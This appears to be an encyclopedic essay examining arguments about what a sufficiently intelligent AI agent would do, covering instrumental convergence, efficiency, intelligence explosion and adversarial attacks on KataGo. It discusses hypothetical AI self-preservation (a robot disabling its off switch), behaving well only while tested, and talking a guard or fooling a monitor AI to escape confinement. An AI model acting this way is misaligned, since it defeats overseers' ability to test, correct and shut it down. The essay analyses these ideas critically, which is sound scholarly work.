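# Reasoning about what a sufficiently intelligent agent would do

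## What the argument says and where it came from

A limit argument infers what an agent will do from the premise that the agent is intelligent or capable enough. Such arguments are common in writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the systems that people worry about do not exist yet, so anyone predicting their behavior has to start from general premises. For example, a developer plans to test an AI system in a simulated office, and a colleague objects that the system would realize the office was fake. A researcher explains the danger of an AI with a harmless task by saying that any capable agent acquires resources. A skeptic hears about a machine that ruins the world to complete a trivial task, and replies that the machine would be too smart to do something so stupid.

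Pessimists and optimists both argue this way, and the steps are much the same:

1. The agent has a goal, G.
2. Some action, B, serves G.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent finds whatever serves its goal, and does it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent with goal G does B.

In the remark about resources, G can be almost anything, and B is acquiring money, energy or computing power. In the simulated office, G is an aim the developers would block if they knew of it, and B is behaving well until the test ends. The skeptic uses the same steps to predict what an agent won't do. Ruining the world serves no goal worth having, the skeptic argues, and an intelligent agent avoids what does not serve its goal, so the machine will not ruin the world.

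Published versions can be just as short. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016), makes the same argument about chess. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while you are off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." Omohundro adds that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding this.

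### The basic terms

An agent is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. People, companies and some robots are agents. A final goal is an outcome an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For Russell's robot, coffee is the final goal and a working power supply is an instrumental one. Intelligence usually has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an intelligent agent need not be wise or kind.

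To compare risky options, theorists give every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivered coffee has utility 100 for the coffee robot and no coffee has utility 0. If the robot sets off at once, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody switches it off on the way, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch first, the chance of delivery rises to 99 percent and the expected utility to 99. An expected utility maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, so this robot disables the switch. But if the detour makes the coffee arrive cold, and cold coffee has a utility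 of only 85, disabling the switch yields 0.99 × 85, or about 84, and an equally intelligent robot sets off at once.

A real agent has more options than it could ever list, and the world changes while it deliberates. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bounded agent*, defines a bounded agent as one with realistic amounts of computing power and memory, noisy sensors, and an environment too big to simulate in full. An unbounded agent is a mathematical construction with unlimited computing power. The difference affects what counts as a good decision. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on AI, describes an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what it would have been best to do ten minutes ago. A bounded agent often does better to act on a reasonable answer now than to keep looking for the best one.

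A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though it need not be perfect. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, any superintelligence would presumably still be bounded, but that is no reason for comfort, since the heat of a supernova is also finite. At tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child, who already plays perfectly. But Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reserve the word for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by physical law. Two people can therefore agree that "a superintelligence would do B" while imagining agents of very different ability.

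### Where the four steps can fail

The assumption that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a goal is the easiest one to make without noticing. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical outline of the case that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) lists as a separate premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". One reason she gives for expecting this is that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, makes a stronger claim in *The Problem* (2025), that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent obstructs them but never changes its aim. This is a substantial claim about how capable systems work, and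 it needs evidence beyond the fact that we call those systems intelligent.

A different mistake about goals weakens the skeptic's remark. Ruining the world is stupid if one's goals include having a world to live in. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might not have that goal. In that case, ruining the world would not be a mistake on the machine's part, even if it looks stupid to a human.

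Step 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because B follows only if it serves G better than the alternatives, with all its drawbacks counted. As the cold coffee example shows, something small can reverse that ranking. Omohundro acknowledges a different kind of exception, "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

The word "sufficiently" can make the argument true but useless. If an AI system fails to do B, a defender can answer that it was not intelligent enough, and can say the same about every later system. If no agent that declines to do B could count as sufficiently intelligent, then step 3 is a definition rather than a forecast. A defender can make the claim falsifiable by saying how much intelligence, or which abilities, the conclusion requires. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky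 set out much of his thinking, explicitly treats "advanced" as a placeholder and then tries to fill it in. It names two abilities needed for resistance to an off switch. The system must know that it is a computer with an off switch and that its goals are less likely to come about if it is off, and it must reason backward from goals to actions across many domains.

The last step goes from finding that an action serves the goal to taking that action. Omohundro's one-sentence version ends in "should", which here is advice about means. Plenty of people know that flossing would help them keep their teeth and still don't floss. The advice predicts what an agent will do only if the agent selects its actions by how well they serve the goal, and only if B is among the actions it considers. An ordinary chess program with a thousand times more computing power looks further ahead among chess moves, but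 it never evaluates buying hardware, because that is not a chess move. Cases like this lie behind much of the impatience with Omohundro's examples. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, took him to be describing AIs of the kind that already existed. On that reading, the chess program is a good counterexample. But the chess robot Omohundro has in mind models the world around its chessboard and can act there. The two machines differ in the range of actions open to them, and the program could be the stronger chess player.

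### From Laplace to Yudkowsky

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that is "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace was writing about determinism and about why humans need probability. The intellect he imagined is perfect, but it has no goals and does nothing. He wrote that the human mind, for all its progress in astronomy, will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Heninger and Johnson argue that the modern expectation that a sufficiently intelligent agent could excel at anything comes from this passage, and they use chaos theory to argue against it.

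Predictions about machines came much later. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The argument that later writers kept returning to comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how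 to keep it under control".

The argument doesn't need most of Good's definition. It needs only a machine that designs machines better than people do, even if it is mediocre at law and poetry. By assumption, people managed to build this machine, so a better designer should be able to build a better one. The machine doesn't have to be perfect, or even close to it. Good himself considered practical limits. He guessed that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were feasible, then one at twice the cost could be ultraintelligent. He also held that the rule of maximizing expected utility has to allow for the expected cost of handling information, "including theorizing", which describes a bounded agent. He declined to speculate about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

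Laplace's intellect and Good's machine are therefore extreme in different ways. Laplace's intellect must account for every force and particle, while Good's machine only has to surpass humans at one task, which a finite machine can do.

That does not make Good's conclusion secure. He moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* then happen, which is again the step from finding to doing. He saw the difficulty. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually instead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) raises two further problems. One is that intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but much worse at designing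 computers. Thorstad directs this objection at David Chalmers's later version of the argument. It does not apply to Good's version, because his machine surpasses humans at design by definition.

The other problem, about growth, does apply to Good. "Better" may mean only slightly better, and good ideas tend to become harder to find. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 percent, then after fifty improvements the machines are about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 percent. Both sequences satisfy Good's premise that each machine can design a better one, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Whether there is an explosion also depends on how fast the gains shrink, which is an empirical question. Good's date was wrong too, since he thought it more probable than not that someone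 would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Good wrote mainly about what machines would be able to do, and Omohundro turned the argument toward what they would try to do. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes "drives" that will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He summarized the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In his example, a chess robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers are very careful. If they put up barriers, it will treat them as problems to solve. This is an early, general version of the everyday argument that "it would see through that". Omohundro reaches the extreme case by reasoning that a system that can modify itself has an incentive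 to remove its own irrationalities, at least where this doesn't take too many resources, and that "the limit of that" is a perfectly rational economic agent.

Bostrom gave the idea its standard philosophical form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources, and would be likely to pursue them. Bostrom's version of step 3 is more careful than most. He writes that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is *more likely* to recognize its instrumental reasons, which describes a trend without a threshold where recognition becomes certain. He adds that knowing an agent's instrumental goals does not make its actions easy to predict, since it may find ways to reach them that no human has considered. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. In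 it he compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, even though humans are far from perfect. Like Good's argument, this comparison relies only on one side being more capable than the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about the same ideas in many essays and reference entries. Much of the current vocabulary comes from him, including the term *efficient* relative to humans, which describes an agent that makes no errors humans can systematically predict. Some of the people most sympathetic to the argument saw that it needed firmer support. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to build a mathematical model of it.

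One reader of the Arbital entry complained that its author seemed to switch between studying an extremely powerful agent and placing most of the difficulty earlier, with systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The LessWrong entry on superintelligence partly concedes the point. It says that most of the problems it has in mind should appear well short of superintelligence, so that assuming one is "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary". If so, the extreme case is useful mainly because it makes it easier to see conclusions that already hold for weaker systems. Other conclusions may hold only at the extreme. Laplace's intellect is certain of the whole future, but a mind with twice the knowledge of a human need not be certain of any of it. Every system that anyone will build has finite memory and time, which leaves the question of when reasoning about the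 extreme case tells us anything about a finite one.

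## How to predict an agent smarter than oneself

Anyone who makes a limit argument is predicting something more intelligent than they are, and people have long doubted that this is possible. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So if you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the same difficulty when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

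### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky argues in *Vingean uncertainty* that we can often predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions better than the actions themselves. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew it was choosing moves to win. An ordinary player could be nearly certain of losing to it while unsure what each of its moves would be.

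The entry shows how this can be true, even though a game consists only of moves, by describing an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then identical for both machines, yet you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue, because your probabilities cover some terrible moves that you can't recognize as terrible. Suppose 5 percent of your probability falls on losing blunders at every turn. RandomBlue has only about a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without one (0.95 to the 40th power), while Deep Blue avoids nearly all of them. A surprising move from RandomBlue is therefore probably a bad move picked by chance, while one from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed.

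To predict that Deep Blue will win, we need to know its goal, have good evidence of its skill, and know who it is playing. If it plays an exact copy of itself, we can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Humans can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence's moves in that game would not surprise us.

We can still predict some of what an agent will do when we don't know its goal, though less than if we did. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. The argument for instrumental convergence relies on the same kind of guess.

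### What "unpredictable" means

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends what sounds like the opposite view in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He calls an intelligent system unpredictable if we cannot tell exactly, and every time, which actions it will choose, even when we know its final goals. His proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable generalizes the chess puzzle. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can predict its decisions accurately. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

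At most, the proof rules out predicting *all* of the agent's decisions. A weak chess player can still predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The proof also doesn't cover other ways of predicting. Somebody with a copy of a chess program can find out what it will do by running it, without being good at chess.

Yampolskiy accepts most of what Yudkowsky claims. He allows that statistical predictions can beat chance, and that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their systems would try to win. He even holds that "all sufficiently intelligent agents" will converge on the same instrumental goals, which is a bolder prediction than Bostrom's. He and Yudkowsky differ more over what follows for safety. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. But some guarantees do not require knowing what the agent will choose. Deep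 Blue's programmers could be sure that it would never move a rook diagonally, because they wrote the part of the program that generated its possible moves.

Such guarantees are harder to get outside chess because people don't know all the rules of the real world. Arbital compares humans trying to set an upper limit on a superintelligence's abilities to people in the 10th century trying to set one on 20th-century technology. However, being unable to foresee an agent's methods doesn't prove that it is intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI might surprise us because it searches among options that humans handle badly, even if it is less competent than a human overall.

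### Efficiency

Most limit arguments are about what an agent will do on the way to winning, which you can't predict well just from knowing that it will win. Yudkowsky's main tool for predicting this is the concept of efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The definition has one part for beliefs and one for plans.

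An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. In symbols, given everything you know,

E(agent's estimate − true value) = 0

A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star could be 10 percent too high, but you can't know beforehand that it will be. If you could, the agent should have been able to use the same reasoning to correct its estimate.

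Arbital compares an efficient agent's estimates to the short-term prices of heavily traded assets. The price of a large company's stock is often wrong, in the sense that it soon rises or falls sharply. But anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 percent changes over a month is almost certainly mistaken, because traders would already have acted on any information that made the changes predictable. We should be at least as skeptical of anyone who claims to know whether an efficient agent's estimate is too high or too low.

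An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of using the same options:

EU(agent's strategy) ≥ EU(S), for every strategy S you can think of

Chess programs are a closer analogy than markets or corporations. Unless you are a grandmaster with hours to think, you should treat a modern program as efficient relative to you, and assume that any of its moves that looks like a mistake is a good move you don't understand. Arbital doesn't extend this to the best human players, who might still occasionally find a better move. Markets offer no analogy because they set prices and don't choose among plans. Corporations choose among plans but are not efficient. A company's stock price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many people had recognized the mistake while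 it was still going on.

A reader's comment under the Arbital entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to everyone. The proof assumes that the agent corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It would then have already found and corrected any error that humans could predict. The argument is valid, but its second assumption is close to the conclusion. An agent could be much better than humans at a task and still be worse at noticing one particular kind of mistake.

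### The paperclip inference

The standard illustration is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody predicts that it will turn a steel mill over to making paperclips (plan X), which would yield a million. You notice that it could use the mill's steel to build a second mill first (plan Y), which would yield three million. If the agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, then one of these is true:

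- It will not choose X.
- It will choose X, because Y has a flaw that you missed.
- It will choose X, because X yields more than you thought.

For everyday purposes, Arbital recommends simply saying that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't do X, because Y would produce more paperclips.

The agent might reject Y for a plan Z that nobody has thought of and that yields fifty million paperclips. If you are right about Y, you should expect at least three million paperclips from whatever the agent does, but you cannot infer which plan it will choose. Each better plan that somebody thinks of raises that minimum and rules out more of the worse plans, but the agent may well choose a plan that nobody has thought of.

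This weakens many limit arguments. Suppose the coffee robot can disable its off switch without any loss to its goal. If the robot is efficient, it will not simply set off and accept a 10 percent chance that somebody switches it off, but it will not necessarily disable the switch. It might take a different corridor, or persuade its owner to go out for the morning. If B serves an efficient agent's goal, we can conclude only that the agent will do B or something at least as good for that goal, which could be more or less alarming than B.

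Assuming that an agent is efficient also makes its mistakes hard to see. When it appears to blunder, we conclude that either our alternative was flawed or its plan was better than it looked. If the agent is not efficient, we will excuse real blunders.

### A test in Go

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture groups of the opponent's stones by enclosing them. Even the best humans can no longer expect to win an equal game against such programs, so Shin started with a two-stone advantage. Professional Go players make the paperclip inference when they face these programs. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reported that when the program leaves an unsettled group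 of its stones undefended, professionals are almost certain that it has an answer ready.

Shin won two games to one. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞, the two stones were worth about 18.5 points at the start of the last game, and Shin won it by 11.5. Arbital had used this handicap as an example of what a superhuman player might overcome. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours, so the result doesn't show how large a handicap KataGo could give with more time. But it illustrates that whether the smarter player wins depends on how much smarter it is and where the two sides start.

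Shin won by steady play that protected his lead. A few years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues had shown in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo could lose without any handicap to an opponent that was bad at Go. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict the replies to its moves, but it had no access to the network's inner workings.

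The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while behind on points. It worked against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead), and a simple rule against passing too soon stopped it. So they trained another, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and the researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than any human at that setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, a search that can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

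Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. They lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary, so these players can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

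KataGo therefore fails both parts of the definition of efficiency. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Anyone who knows the trick can predict that this estimate is too high and can see a better move, which is to save the ring. A professional who relied on the paperclip inference would have wrongly assumed that KataGo had a response to the trick.

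### Do such gaps close?

KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers trained it against the attack. They had not originally designed it to resist attacks, so its flaws could be seen as those of an immature system, which training would fix. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games from positions with threatened rings, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved network.

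Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defenses. For one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the standard type caused the weakness. They found attacks that beat all three defenses.

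| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table used a variant of the ring. To a human, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle the variants they had trained on but lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. An attack exploiting it won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

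These results give the reply some support. The defenses made attacks require more compute, and deeper search usually helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually cover them all. But Go should have been an easy case, since it has fixed rules, few possible moves and programs far above human level, and the gap remained after several deliberate attempts to close it.

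A defender of efficiency can also say that KataGo is the wrong kind of agent to test. It only plays Go, and it doesn't learn during a match, so it can lose to the same trick in game after game. A person who had lost a ring that way would watch for it next time. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that would update a program while its attackers are still looking for weaknesses, but did not test any. An agent that studied its own defeats would probably be much harder to exploit, but KataGo lacks that ability even though it plays Go better than any human.

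## Better than humans, or the best possible agent

"Sufficiently intelligent" can mean relative superiority, which is being better than humans by some stated margin at some stated tasks, or idealized optimality, which is doing the best that any agent with the same goal and options could do. KataGo, for example, is much better at Go than any human, but it can fall for a trick that an amateur can learn, which the best possible player would never do.

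The two can be far apart. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces that can never accomplish anything. Someone who has just learned the game can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish thinks White is winning until it looks far enough ahead to see the rule that ends the game. Yet Stockfish's rating is over 800 points above the highest that any human has reached. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player who is D points stronger can expect to score

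1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, so an 800-point lead means about 99 percent.

Common claims about advanced AI differ in which reading they require:

| Claim about an AI | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It could design better AI systems than people do | Relative superiority at one task |
| It could win a conflict with people | Relative superiority, by enough to make up for whatever people have more of |
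| It makes no mistake that people can foresee | Efficiency relative to humans, which allows no exceptions but still falls short of the best possible |
| It recognizes every test | Something close to idealized optimality, and tests that always differ from real use in a way it can observe |
| It predicts exactly what an individual person will do | Idealized optimality, and perhaps more information than any agent could get |

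People often switch between the two readings without noticing. Someone reasonably argues that an AI could become better than people at strategy and persuasion. A listener suggests keeping it off the internet, and is told that a superintelligence would talk a guard into connecting it. The listener suggests replacing the guard with a second AI, and is told that a superintelligence would fool that too. Each answer may be plausible, but each assumes a little more ability than the one before. By the end, the speaker is describing an agent that can defeat every precaution, but has argued only for one that outperforms people.

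Even if each precaution fails against some level of ability, it doesn't follow that there is one level at which they all fail. We also can't infer from this how capable the first dangerous system will be.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that an agent better than humans is nothing to worry about because a perfect agent is impossible. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) calls this "bounded, therefore harmless."

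### The "god scenario"

Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes how an extreme case can dominate a person's thinking. In his god scenario, an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability at much less than 50 percent, but his mind kept drifting back to it. It influenced which topics he had ideas about and made other outcomes feel less real. This changed when his research made him think concretely about them. He came to think that several world powers would most likely get advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it, and this was also the outcome he worried about most. Existing institutions and their problems would then survive.

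Wulfsohn is describing only his own thinking, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the scenario has led others into bad decisions. One commenter replied that most people working on existential risk from AI don't believe in an extreme version of the scenario. But there is a practical reason to avoid imagining only an all-powerful machine. Nearly every precaution would be equally useless against it, so someone with this habit has little reason to ask which precautions are better, even though a good one could decide the outcome with an AI that is merely better than people.

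### Is there such a thing as "smarter than humans"?

Other critics think that even the idea of relative superiority is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and notes that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly also expects specialized minds to beat any mind that tries to do everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He points out that machines as a group outdo people at physical feats, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

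This is a good objection to the idea that an AI passes human level on a single scale and is then better at everything. It is weaker against the claim that AI could outperform people at specific tasks, which Kelly expects to happen. An AI that is bad at finding acorns could still be better than people at designing AI systems.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel agrees with Kelly in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another, if all possible problems count equally. Hoel knows that real problems are not all equally likely, so he relies on a looser principle, that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others. He concludes that superintelligence is impossible because no system can "perform all functions perfectly". But humans don't perform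 all functions perfectly either, and they are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, as one of his readers replied. Hoel wrote the essay in 2017 and later added that single systems had begun to do very well at multiple tasks. He now expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still doubted that true superintelligence was possible.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the same theorem in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". MIRI's reply uses coin flips to show why the theorem doesn't limit real minds. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next flip, and no method of prediction would beat guessing. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. One method, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes only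 that the coin has some fixed bias, and that any bias is as likely as any other. After M heads and N tails, it predicts

P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67 percent. A rule that always predicts 73 percent is only good for one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule can learn any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one-third for heads, but a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. So one mind can be better than another across the problems the world actually presents, even though neither is better across all conceivable problems.

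Chollet's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and other people. He writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," and he points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He argues that if their surroundings hold them back, those surroundings would hold back a superhuman AI too. MIRI replies that the brightest humans have nearly the same brains as everyone else, so we can learn little from them about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. It also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. MIRI argues that an AI may need some experience of the world, but not necessarily a lot.

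AlphaGo Zero, however, could play as many practice games as its computers allowed, and the rules determined who had won each one. Few fields offer this advantage. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because the answer requires experiments, and experiments on living things take time. AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can surpass human knowledge where practice is fast and results are clear, but Chollet's argument is stronger in fields that lack these conditions.

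Kelly also asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. In Go and chess they clearly were not, since programs now play far better than any person. Grace says it is an open question how much room there is above human ability in the fields that matter most, though she guesses there is a lot. She expects plenty of room wherever people use very inefficient methods. For example, people can keep only a few digits in their heads, but storing digits doesn't seem hard in itself. So somebody might have predicted, even before calculators existed, that machines would do arithmetic much faster than people.

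Superhuman ability can also look ordinary. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) discusses AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games. Its authors would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning a hundred games before humans won one. Yet AlphaZero mostly followed established theory and found no secret shortcut to winning.

### Better than one person, or better than everyone

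"Better than humans" also leaves open whether we are comparing an AI with one person or with all of society. Grace thinks people often confuse the two. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. A large number of AIs might, and Grace guesses they would be better than people at sharing information and working together.

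How much people gain by working together depends on the task. MIRI mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. But Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can design a better airliner than any single engineer could. The article is part of a long-running dispute about whether large companies are already superintelligent.

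People have used the comparison to argue that AI is not the real danger, or that the danger is manageable. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence, they are really describing capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers that a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean fusion power will never exist. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, argues that humans can control things with superhuman abilities because they already control nation states and large companies.

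Arbital denies that companies are superintelligences. They are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, but on other tasks they are rarely much better than their best employee. If a company the size of Microsoft had been asked to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player. Companies also think no faster than their staff, and they are not efficient, because they make mistakes that outsiders can see.

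The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to that last argument in a comment under Arbital's entry on efficiency. Being smarter than humans in every way is sufficient for many interesting phenomena, he wrote, but it is "not a necessary condition for almost anything." He argued that safety doesn't become a different kind of problem once an AI has no weaknesses left, so the inefficiency of companies is weak evidence about whether they are a useful analogy. A commenter replied that we should expect efficiency from any mind with enough cognitive power, but conceded that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

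Christiano's point applies to much of the table above. An AI could design its successor, or win a conflict, and still make mistakes that people can foresee. But the differences that Arbital lists matter to Bowkis's argument. Companies are made of people, who work at human speed, can go to prison, and would mostly refuse to help destroy humanity. Much of our control over companies depends on these features, and an AI system might have none of them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* adds that the most powerful human organizations are governments, which people have often failed to control.

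### How much material is skill worth?

To win a conflict, an AI would have to be superior enough to make up for what people have more of. Chess players can measure this kind of trade-off by having the stronger player start without some pieces, which is called giving odds.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, responds to the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, should beat Stockfish about once in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by playing safely and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to win.

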